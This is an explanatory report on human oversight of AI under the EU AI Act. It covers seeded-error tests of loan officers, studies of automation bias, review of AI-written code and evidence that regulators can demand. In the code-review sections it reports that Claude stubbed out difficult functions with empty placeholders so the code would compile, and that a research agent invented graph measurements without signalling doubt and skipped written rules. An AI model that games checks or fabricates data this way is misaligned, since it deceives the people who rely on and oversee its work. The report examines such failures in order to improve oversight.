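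The European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers both documents and tests. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. If it progresses as fast as the quality management standard did, the Commission could cite it in the second half of 2027, shortly before the credit-scoring duties begin. The draft's public table of contents lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, on moving to a safe state, and on testing for automation bias. The testing clause is less than a page long and the standard isn't sector-specific, so it is unlikely to contain a catch rate for loan officers.

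The draft also distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert and monitoring continuously, and a tester has to take this into account. If officers see only the applications that trigger an alert, and the alert flags 60 of 100 wrong scores, officers who catch 80% of the flagged ones catch only 48 of the 100. Testing them only on flagged applications would give a catch rate of 80% instead of 48%.

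Oversight can be effective without officers reviewing every application. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and can step in may protect people better than someone who rubber-stamps each decision. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO, the UK regulator, reported signs of a similar problem in hiring, where many employers that use automated recruitment probably make some decisions without meaningful human involvement.

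### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) is the Act's most specific oversight rule. If a remote biometric identification system matches a face to a person, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

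A program can check most of this. It fails the deployer if the log contains an action with fewer than two confirmations, two confirmations from the same account, or a confirmation that came after the action. But two people can meet these conditions without both checking the match carefully. For example, the second person might see that the first has already confirmed it and click "confirm" two seconds later.

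A tester can check whether two people verify matches separately by planting 100 false matches. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm about 9 of the same false matches (30% of 30). If the second person always copies the first, both will confirm the same 30, and the second check will catch none of the first person's mistakes.

A result of 20 could mean that the second person is copying the first, or that some of the planted faces look so similar that most people would confuse them. To find out which, the tester can hide the first person's answer and repeat the test with other false matches of the same difficulty. If the overlap falls to 10, copying was probably the cause. The draft standard has a clause on mechanisms that keep reviewers independent and another on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches.

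### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in lending and hiring (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). It first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes. They also each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

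The team then trained two kinds of AI to predict how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither. In 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair one and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The team told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

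The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. EU Policy Lab's short summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports the second finding but leaves out the 55% rate, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the professionals usually followed the AI's recommendations.

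Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, and with the fair AI this preference disappeared. Accounts of the generic AI's effect on women differ, even within the full report. According to the executive summary, it introduced a bias against women. According to the detailed analysis, it reduced gender discrimination overall, but male professionals who used it went from favouring women to favouring men. In both accounts, the generic AI turned choices against Italian applicants.

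In a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the same team concluded that the main problem was distrust of algorithms rather than automation bias. But rejecting advice did not make the professionals good overseers. Without AI, lenders got back about 109 units per loan, no better than if they had chosen at random. With the generic AI they got back 110, although they would have got back 120 by following its advice. The true difference between 110 and 120 may be smaller, because the team had no separate group of applicants to test its models on.

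The experiment also shows why an auditor should not rely on questionnaires, since an officer who reports always checking the score critically may believe it and be wrong. How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it, and they rated the two AIs as equally fair.

Other studies found very different levels of reliance. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose the candidates a racially biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time, although they chose from all groups equally without AI. Because results range from 55% to 90%, a bank can hardly predict how its own officers will behave without testing them.

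Human oversight appears to have made candidate lists fairer at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates over 27 months. Recruiters saw a list of AI recommendations and could use it or go straight to their own search. They measured whether equally qualified women and men were equally likely to be chosen. By this measure, recruiters who searched on their own produced fairer lists than the AI did. Recruiters who reviewed the AI's list and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

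The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which may have helped. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the job was to fill, so the searches with and without AI are not fully comparable. The measure covers gender fairness but not whether the recruiters noticed unsuitable candidates.

### The arithmetic of a seeded-error test

In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A *seeded-error test* applies this idea by placing known errors among the outputs that people review and counting how many they catch. The tester also has to count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn, because overturning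 them introduces new errors.

Suppose a bank gives two branches the same 2,000 loan recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Result | Northern branch | Southern branch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 80 | 30 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 76 of 1,900 | 19 of 1,900 |
| Errors after review | 156 | 49 |

Without review there would have been 100 errors. The northern officers increased the number to 156, and the southern officers reduced it to 49. Yet the northern branch overrode 96 outputs and the southern branch 89, so an auditor who only counted the overrides in the log would see almost no difference between the branches.

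The condition for oversight to help follows from these counts. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. For each output reviewed, review removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces errors only if:

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With 5% of outputs wrong, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-override rate. The northern branch fails because its catch rate of 0.20 times 0.05 is 0.010, less than its false-override rate of 0.04 times 0.95, which is 0.038. The southern branch passes because 0.70 × 0.05 is 0.035, more than 0.01 × 0.95, which is 0.0095.

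The same officers can increase the total number of errors if the model improves. Suppose a new version is wrong in 1% of cases, or 20 of 2,000, and the southern officers keep the same rates. They catch 14 errors but wrongly overturn about 20 of the 1,980 correct outputs, so the total rises from 20 to about 26. At their rates, review reduces errors only if more than about 1.4% of outputs are wrong. The bank should therefore repeat the calculation whenever the vendor updates the model, and might have officers review only the applications where the model is most likely to be wrong.

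Officers may also pay less attention when the model is better. Kaya and Bogers describe an earlier study of this in recruiting, in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI. A tester should therefore not save time by making every fifth output wrong, because officers who see that many errors will probably check more carefully than they would in an ordinary week.

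The calculation assumes, among other things, that every override of a wrong output produces the right decision. This is true if the only choices are approval and refusal, but an officer who overrides a wrong credit limit can replace it with another wrong one.

Another assumption is that all errors are equally bad. Suppose the 100 planted errors are all approvals of people who cannot repay, and each would cost the bank €5,000. Suppose also that the wrongly overturned outputs are all approvals of people who can repay, and each costs the bank €300 in lost profit. The northern branch then saves the bank €100,000 and costs it €22,800, so the bank could call its oversight a success. But 76 people have wrongly lost a loan, and Article 14 is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the bank's profits. The bank should report both kinds of error separately, however it weights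 them.

The tester must also know which outputs are wrong. This is easy for a misread salary or a score calculated from another applicant's file, but harder for discrimination. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but an overseer could reasonably consider the selection fair. A tester therefore couldn't plant this case as an indisputable error. The disparity is also visible only when someone looks at all 20 candidates together, while the officers in a seeded-error test judge one file at a time.

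A test for the southern branch could run as follows:

1. Engineers prepare 100 wrong outputs based on failures that the system has had or could have, such as misread salaries, mixed-up files and missing warnings. An officer must be able to detect each error from the available information.
2. Two experienced officers who will not take part check the other 1,900 outputs and replace any whose correctness they disagree about.
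3. Twenty officers review the outputs in random order, at their normal pace and on their normal screen. The results do not affect real customers.
4. An error counts as caught only if the officer changes the decision to the right one. Noticing it and approving the loan anyway counts as a miss.
5. The branch passes if errors fall by at least 30% overall and officers catch at least half of each type of error.

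The southern branch caught 49 errors, which meets the overall target. It must also meet a minimum for each type of error, so officers cannot pass by finding every misread salary but no mixed-up files. The branch's true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%, based on the Wilson interval. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this range, because the same 20 officers made all the decisions and some are better than others.

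Passing this test does not show that the bank needs the AI. Gaube and colleagues describe a stricter standard, *synergy*, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. If the southern officers would have made only 40 errors on the same applications without recommendations, their 49 errors with the AI would show that they are a useful check on the system, but also that they make better decisions without it.

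### Who answers for automation bias

If officers miss too many errors because they trust the score, it is unclear whether the vendor or the bank has broken the law. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires the provider (here, the vendor) to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer (the bank). The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but only the bank controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much officers rely on the score.

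Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor can't meet its duty just by adding a sentence about automation bias to the instructions, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the measures have to work. They also argue that the bank shares the duty as far as it controls the causes of automation bias. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and support. They believe a court should interpret those words in light of Article 14, but no court has yet ruled on this.

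A seeded-error test can help to separate the two companies' responsibilities if the tester changes one thing at a time. Suppose four similar groups of officers each review 100 planted errors, and this is how many they catch:

| Screen | Usual workload | Half the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 48 | 52 |
| New screen, with the bank statement beside the salary | 71 | 76 |

Officers catch 23 or 24 more errors with the new screen, but only 4 or 5 more when their workload is halved. The vendor is therefore in the best position to fix the problem. If the workload had made the larger difference, the bank would have to give its officers more time.

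Proving automation bias after the event is harder. One wrong refusal does not prove it, because an officer who agreed with a wrong score may have reached the same conclusion independently. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, such as timestamps that suggest officers were not paying attention. They think an experiment re-enacting the officers' work would be too expensive in most cases. If the bank had run a seeded-error test before the dispute, the psychologists could use its measurements.

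They also warn that the law's focus on automation bias could encourage the opposite mistake, distrusting algorithms too much. A vendor worried about fines could cover its screens with warnings that the score may be wrong. If this raised the southern branch's false-override rate from 1% to 3%, the officers would overturn 57 correct outputs instead of 19. The paper proposes that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including their tendency towards too much distrust.

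### Should these tests be mandatory?

In February 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, the economist Johannes Walter argued in *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) that the Act's conformity assessment for every high-risk use should test whether people can judge an algorithm's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest version of this test would compare the results under human oversight with the results if nobody had intervened.

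Walter drew on an experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Telling them how their past decisions had turned out improved both their recognition of the bias and their decisions. The bank could give its officers similar feedback by showing them, after each test, which errors they had missed and which correct outputs they had overturned. It would then need new errors for the next test.

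Walter proposed in the policy brief that the law should limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight where it fails the test. The proposal in an article for The Parliament Magazine, which also called for randomised controlled trials, was that nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that oversight cannot prevent. The second proposal fits the adopted Act better, because Article 14 requires effective oversight of every high-risk system. A bank whose northern branch makes the results worse therefore cannot just remove its officers and let the software decide.

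The Act does not require the tests that Walter proposed, but the vendor's technical documentation must assess the oversight measures. As part of that assessment, a vendor could run a seeded-error test with officers from several banks. Each bank would still need to test its own staff under its own workload.

Cost is the most common objection. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect little support for it from legislators and standards bodies. Reviewing 2,000 outputs at three minutes each takes 100 hours, which costs €5,000 at €50 an hour, not counting the time needed to prepare the errors and analyse the results. For a bank that scores 500,000 applications a year, the officers' time would cost one cent per application. A company that makes 300 such decisions a year would need almost seven years of decisions to reach 2,000, so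 it would make more sense for its vendor to combine results from many small customers.

Another objection is that people behave differently in a test. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment judged applicants on six characteristics without meeting them. Officers who know that a batch contains hidden errors will probably search for them. Behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

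Planting errors in everyday work makes the test more realistic and takes less of the officers' time. If 20 officers each review 40 files a day and the bank plants one error in every 200 files, the officers will see four planted errors a day and 100 in five weeks. At three minutes each, these take five hours in total. To estimate the false-override rate, experienced colleagues have to recheck a sample of the ordinary outputs that officers overturned. The bank must also use invented applicants and stop their letters before they go out. If it altered a real customer's file, that customer could lose a loan because of the test.

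Officers may object that the bank is secretly monitoring them. A named officer's catch rate would often be poor evidence for dismissing them, but a manager who wanted to do so might be tempted to use it. Each officer sees only about five planted errors in the five-week test, so one who misses three may have been unlucky. Punishing officers for missed errors could also make them overturn more scores to be safe, and each extra percentage point of false overrides adds 19 errors per 1,900 correct outputs.

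The bank can reduce these problems by telling officers that it plants errors but not when, reporting results only for whole branches, and agreeing with staff representatives not to use the results for discipline or pay. The bank then couldn't use this test to identify an officer who never opens a file, but it might still be able to do so from its ordinary logs.

A poor test result may also reflect the overseers' working conditions more than their ability. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three to check an AI's grading of student tests. The groups had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses.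 If the northern officers have 15 seconds per application, the bank should change their workload and repeat the test before concluding that they are poor overseers.

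## Human review of code written by AI

An AI coding assistant can write code faster than the credit vendor's programmers can read it, which puts them in the same position as officers with 15 seconds per application. Unlike the credit software, a coding assistant is seldom a high-risk system itself under the AI Act, because Annex III does not include writing software among the high-risk uses. A version designed to rate programmers' performance would be high-risk, because Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

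The credit-scoring system is high-risk and the vendor is its provider, regardless of who or what writes the code. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) describes the same principle for banks, which stay responsible for the code they run even if an AI agent wrote it. Annex IV requires the vendor to document how it developed the system, including, where relevant, its use of other companies' pre-trained systems and tools. A coding assistant could count as such a tool, so a cautious vendor would name it.

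Article 17 also requires procedures for verifying the design and for testing during and after development. But neither provision requires a person to read every line of code or the vendor to record which lines an AI wrote. Article 14 does not require either of these things. It covers human oversight of a system in use, so it applies to the loan officers, not the programmers.

### A million lines in eleven days

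Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the old version had 535,496 lines and that the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude. That is about 49,000 lines of old code a day. The new code was longer, with 1,009,272 lines added, or about 92,000 a day.

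People read code much more slowly than this. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), analysed programs that developers had written and reviewed on a training course. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, although reviewers still missed almost half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read code as long as the old Bun, and about 5,000 hours to read the new lines. Keeping up with Claude would have taken almost 60 people reading full-time. At $100 an hour, reading the new lines would have cost about $500,000, three times the $165,000 that Sumner estimates for the AI's work.

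Sumner read much of the new code alongside the old, but he relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a test suite written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one platform, the suite made almost 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that no tests were skipped.

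Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked whether the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, Claude at first made some code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them.

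The new version introduced 19 known regressions (features that had worked before and now failed), all of which Sumner's team has fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but Rust removes the equivalent check from the version that users receive. The removed code also updated a list that Bun needed, so the failure appeared only in the users' version. A vendor should therefore test the exact build that its customers will run.

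Nineteen faults is a low count for a million lines, but it includes only those that someone noticed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. Few projects start with an old program to copy and more than a million checks, and the credit vendor would have neither if it asked an assistant to write a new feature.

### Deciding what people must read

One option is to focus human review on the code that matters most to regulators. Kang proposes sorting each programming task into one of three tiers before an AI agent starts work. The tier depends on whether the code affects a function that regulators reserve for human oversight, how close the code is to customers, whether the bank can undo the change, and how sensitive the data are.

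| Tier | Example | What people do | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowering the credit approval threshold | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, and the result before release | Reviewer, times, reasons, changes made, signed authorisation |
| 2 | Adding a date filter to a banking app | Approve the release | Reviewer and signed approval |
| 3 | Changing an internal test tool | Step in if monitoring finds a problem | Automatic release record |

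The records for all three tiers also include the reason for the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, and the results of tests and security scans.

Kang has tested the scheme only on paper. He compared it with the Bank of Thailand's AI policy, which requires human involvement in credit approval, and estimated that programmers would keep about 91% of the speed they gain from unsupervised agents. He assumed that 70% of tasks fall in tier 3, 20% in tier 2 and 10% in tier 1, and that programmers work at 98%, 85% and 55% of full speed in those tiers. A credit-scoring vendor would probably have far more tier 1 work. If 60% of its tasks were in tier 1 and 20% in each of the others, it would keep about 70% of the speed gain. Kang also links tier 1 to Article 14, though this link is his own interpretation.

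The published sorting rules also contain a mistake. They check whether customers use the code directly before they check whether it feeds into credit approval. Suppose a programmer changes the app screen where applicants enter their income, and the bank has not listed that screen as a regulated function. The rules assign the change to tier 2 because customers use the screen, and the credit-approval check never runs. An internal tool that supplied the same income figure would reach that check and get tier 1. This contradicts Kang's sketch of a proof that higher risk never leads to less oversight. Moving the credit-approval check to the top would solve the problem.

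Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tried a different approach on TMAP8, software that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel, moves through the materials of a fusion power plant. TMAP8's developers follow a strict nuclear quality standard. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules the researchers wrote into a file that the coding agent reads at the start of each session. Every saved change must record how much the AI contributed and link to a description of the change's purpose. The project keeps logs of the conversations with the agent. The person directing the agent counts as the author, and a different person must review the work. An AI reviewer can help but cannot replace the human reviewer.

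They tested the rules by adding two simulations that people could compare with published experiments. In the first, the agent had to reproduce a published model but left out a term for tritium released as defects in the material heal, which the published description had left ambiguous. The simulation then overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The team found the error through human review and extensive testing, not through automated checks alone. In the second, the agent had to read measurements off a graph and made some of them up without indicating any doubt, so someone had to redo the work by hand.

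The agents also overlooked some of the written rules during long sessions. Bhave and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing essential rules with a program that runs before each change is saved and can add the session log automatically. They found that AI-written summaries of the logs obscured some of the agent's decisions, so an inspector would need the full logs.

The first simulation would be a useful warning for the credit vendor. If an assistant builds an affordability calculation from an ambiguous policy document, its code may match the document and still be wrong. The trial shows that a team can follow the rules and still work quickly. One simulation took about six hours, while a similar one had previously taken four or five days, though this was not a controlled comparison. The trial does not show that the rules reduced errors, because it had no comparison group working without them.

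Neither scheme shows how carefully a reviewer read the code. The vendor could check this with a seeded-error test, planting known faults in the code, but would also need a signed build record to show that the bank runs the same code that was reviewed.

### What can replace reading

A vendor that cannot read all its code can use three kinds of check, each of which leaves something for a person to judge.

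| Check | What a good result establishes | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Whether those results are right and which cases are missing |
| Comparison with the old program | Both programs give the same results on the inputs tried | Whether the old results were right and the inputs typical |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input the statement covers | Whether the statement expresses what the software should do |

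Tests work best if someone other than the code's author decides what the right results are. If one assistant writes both the affordability calculation and its tests, it may treat a yearly bonus as monthly income in both, and every test will pass. Automatic tools that look for crashes would miss this because the program runs normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures those tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best.

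The vendor can compare an old program with its replacement in the same way as two versions of a model. If 100,000 randomly chosen stored applications give identical results in both programs, the vendor can be 95% confident that the programs differ on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 similar applications. The comparison would not reveal errors that both programs share. Bun's new code, for example, contained a counting error copied from the old code. The error caused crashes only after a separate mistake in the translation exposed it. Likewise, if the old scoring program treated self-employed applicants unfairly, a replacement that treated them the same way would pass.

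A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The method has four steps:

1. It starts with a small test program that the library's developers already use to feed it random data and look for crashes.
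2. A tool combines the test program and the library into one program and generates a precise statement that it never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof of that statement. If it finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement for the repaired version.
4. A proof checker called Rocq accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but hardly anyone needs to read them, because the checker can verify the proof without anyone having to trust the AI. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had argued for this approach a year earlier in *Prediction* (2025). He wrote that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the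 AI try again.

A library can have a serious bug even when a proof about code that uses it is valid. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) constructs an example in which a function reads a file in pieces. Before each read, the function should check how many bytes are left, but it checks the size of the whole file instead. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40, only 24 are left, so the function reads 16 bytes past the end. This could expose other data in memory. The proof correctly shows that a test program never crashes, but it misses the bug because that program reads only once.

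Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries to see how much the existing test programs leave out. On average, the test programs used 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to other software. They used AI agents to write broader test programs, which used 89.3% of the functions and called them in any permitted order. These figures don't measure how many bugs were missed. Nobody has yet proved that the libraries pass the broader programs. Such a proof is harder because it has to cover sequences of calls of any length.

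The statement being proved therefore needs the most careful human review. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which researchers asked an AI tool to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The tool added the condition that x is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but anyone can check this example.

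Reviewing the statement of what was proved takes much less time than reading the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the required properties and how the processor works. At 200 lines an hour, reading those 26,000 lines would take 130 hours, compared with 32,500 for the proofs. The 130 hours is probably an underestimate, because a formal specification is harder to read than ordinary code.

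For part of its oversight software, the credit vendor could prove that whenever an officer overrides a score, the letter to the applicant contains the officer's decision. But this statement would also be true if a bug disabled the override button, because no officer could then override a score. The vendor would have to prove separately that the button works for every application, and someone who understands Article 14 would have to notice if that proof was missing.

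## What evidence regulators could require and how it can fail

If a financial supervisor asks about human oversight, the credit vendor could provide a signed statement or a test that the supervisor can repeat on the bank's own loan officers. The AI Act gives authorities wide powers to collect evidence but mostly does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

### Six forms of evidence

Suppose the vendor claims that its software reads at least 95% of salaries correctly and that loan officers catch most of its mistakes. The table ranks six forms of evidence for such claims, from weakest to strongest. The costs are rough estimates for the credit case at €50 an hour and exclude building the software and its logs.

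| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | Rough cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which company vouches for the system | Whether the claim is true | €50 | Nobody, without other evidence |
| Document, such as a test report | What the vendor reports having tested, and the result | Whether the test happened as described | €10,000 | Any reader, but only for gaps and contradictions |
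| Log extract | What the system and the officers did in particular cases | Other cases, and events the software never logged | €500 for 100 records | An authority that can also see the bank statements |
| Test package | Whether the vendor's test gives the reported result | Whether the test data resemble real applications | €4,000, then €100 per rerun | An authority with an engineer |
| Rerun by an independent body on new data | Whether the result holds for statements the vendor has never seen | Whether officers catch the remaining mistakes | €6,000 | An authority that receives the body's data and code |
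| Test on the actual reviewers | How many mistakes remain after review | Whether officers are as careful on other days | €14,500 | An authority that can repeat the test with other errors |

A careful reader can sometimes find faults in a document without running any software. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied published reports on hiring software. In some, the stated selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number of applicants, although all three figures were in the same table.

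A vendor that picks the records for a log extract can leave out embarrassing ones, so the supervisor should draw the records at random. Even then, if the software misreads 1% of salaries, there is about a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 records contains no misread salary.

An independent body adds little if it only repeats the vendor's test on the vendor's data. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders seldom see the results of internal audits and do not regard them as independent. Hiring an outside firm solves only part of this problem, because the firm also needs its own data. Most of the €6,000 in the table pays for 1,000 new bank statements, with two people each spending three minutes per statement to establish the correct salary.

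The test on reviewers takes a lot of staff time because outputs have to be checked before the officers review them. Two experienced colleagues each spend 95 hours checking that the 1,900 supposedly correct outputs are correct, and the officers then spend 100 hours reviewing.

How the forms of evidence rank depends on the claim. An inspector who wants to find out why the bank refused one applicant in March needs her log record, and a test on officers in June could not replace it. For a property that engineers can state exactly, a machine-checked proof can be stronger than any test. The stronger forms also depend on the weaker ones, since nobody can rerun a test without a document that states the claim and the pass condition.

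### How an assurance case joins the evidence

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions it depends on. The vendor and the bank could write one for the claim that the bank's loan officers can oversee the scoring system effectively. They would divide that claim into smaller, testable claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
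|---|---|---|
| Officers interpret the scores correctly | 20 officers who had read the guide gave 225 right answers out of 240 | The 12 test outputs are typical |
| Officers catch enough errors | In the southern branch, review reduced errors from 100 to 49 | The planted errors resemble real ones |
| An override takes effect | After 500 test overrides, every letter contained the officer's decision | The test covered every way of overriding a score |
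| The bank uses the version that the vendor tested | The model's hash in the log matches the hash in the test report | Nothing else that affects the result has changed |

An inspector would probably start with the assumptions behind the seeded-error test. If most customers who complain say that the system overstated their debts, but the test included no incorrect debt figures, the catch rate is weak evidence about the errors that matter most to those customers.

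The inspector would next look for missing evidence. The assurance case concerns all the bank's officers but cites only the southern branch. In the northern branch, review increased the number of errors from 100 to 156. Omitting this result can make the assurance case misleading even if every line is accurate, so the inspector should ask for a list of every test the companies ran, including those they abandoned.

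Evidence can also stop supporting a claim after a model is updated. The southern officers achieved their result when 5% of the model's outputs were wrong. If an update reduced that to 1%, their review would add errors.

Finally, the main claim could be false even if all four smaller claims are true. Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights, but none of the four claims covers discrimination, which officers can hardly notice when they see one file at a time.

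An assurance case makes these attacks easier because its assumptions are written down. But a vendor could write a persuasive one that rests entirely on declarations and documents. If vendors labelled each piece of evidence with its form, inspectors could more easily spot claims supported only by a signature.

### What EU authorities may already demand

Article 21 of the EU AI Act will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. It requires a provider that receives a reasoned request to give the authority all the information and documentation needed to show that its system complies. The European Commission's text of Article 74 lets an authority examine the provider's data sets remotely through a programming interface, where appropriate. The authority could use this access to rerun a test without taking customers' data away. It can request source code only as a last resort.

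Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, adds that EU product law lets market surveillance authorities inspect a company's premises without warning. Notified bodies, which assess some systems before sale, have weaker powers. They can demand more tests or run their own. The Commission originally proposed giving them access to the source code as well, but the final Act does not. Söderlund thinks providers' fears of leaks may explain the change.

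Under *Article 77* of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. If an equality body suspects that the bank's system disadvantages women and the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test, which the supervisor must do within a reasonable time. The refused applicants themselves have no right to have the system tested.

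Söderlund describes this arrangement as *qualified transparency*, a term from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. Expert bodies see what they need, including trade secrets, but must keep it confidential. The arrangement works only if these bodies have technical and legal expertise, independence, and the power to impose penalties. Söderlund concludes that the Act meets these conditions on paper but doubts that authorities will have enough money and staff. The authorities also decide for themselves whether to investigate. Because the credit vendor assesses its own system, the supervisor may be the first outsider to examine the file, possibly years after the first sale.

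An authority can demand the test reports and the data, but Annex IV does not explicitly require the vendor to keep its scoring code and settings in a form that someone else can run. The authority might therefore receive everything the Act lists and still spend weeks reconstructing the test.

Two American proposals from late 2026 would give outsiders access much earlier. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for evaluators inside laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Neither proposal is law, and both concern the most advanced models rather than credit scoring. But an evaluator inside a company could learn of tests the company ran and never reported, which a supervisor reading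 a finished file could easily miss.

### Published bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of certain hiring software since July 2023. Employers that use such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. For each group, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

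For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, about as long as a determined job seeker might. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,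 23 said the law did not apply to them.

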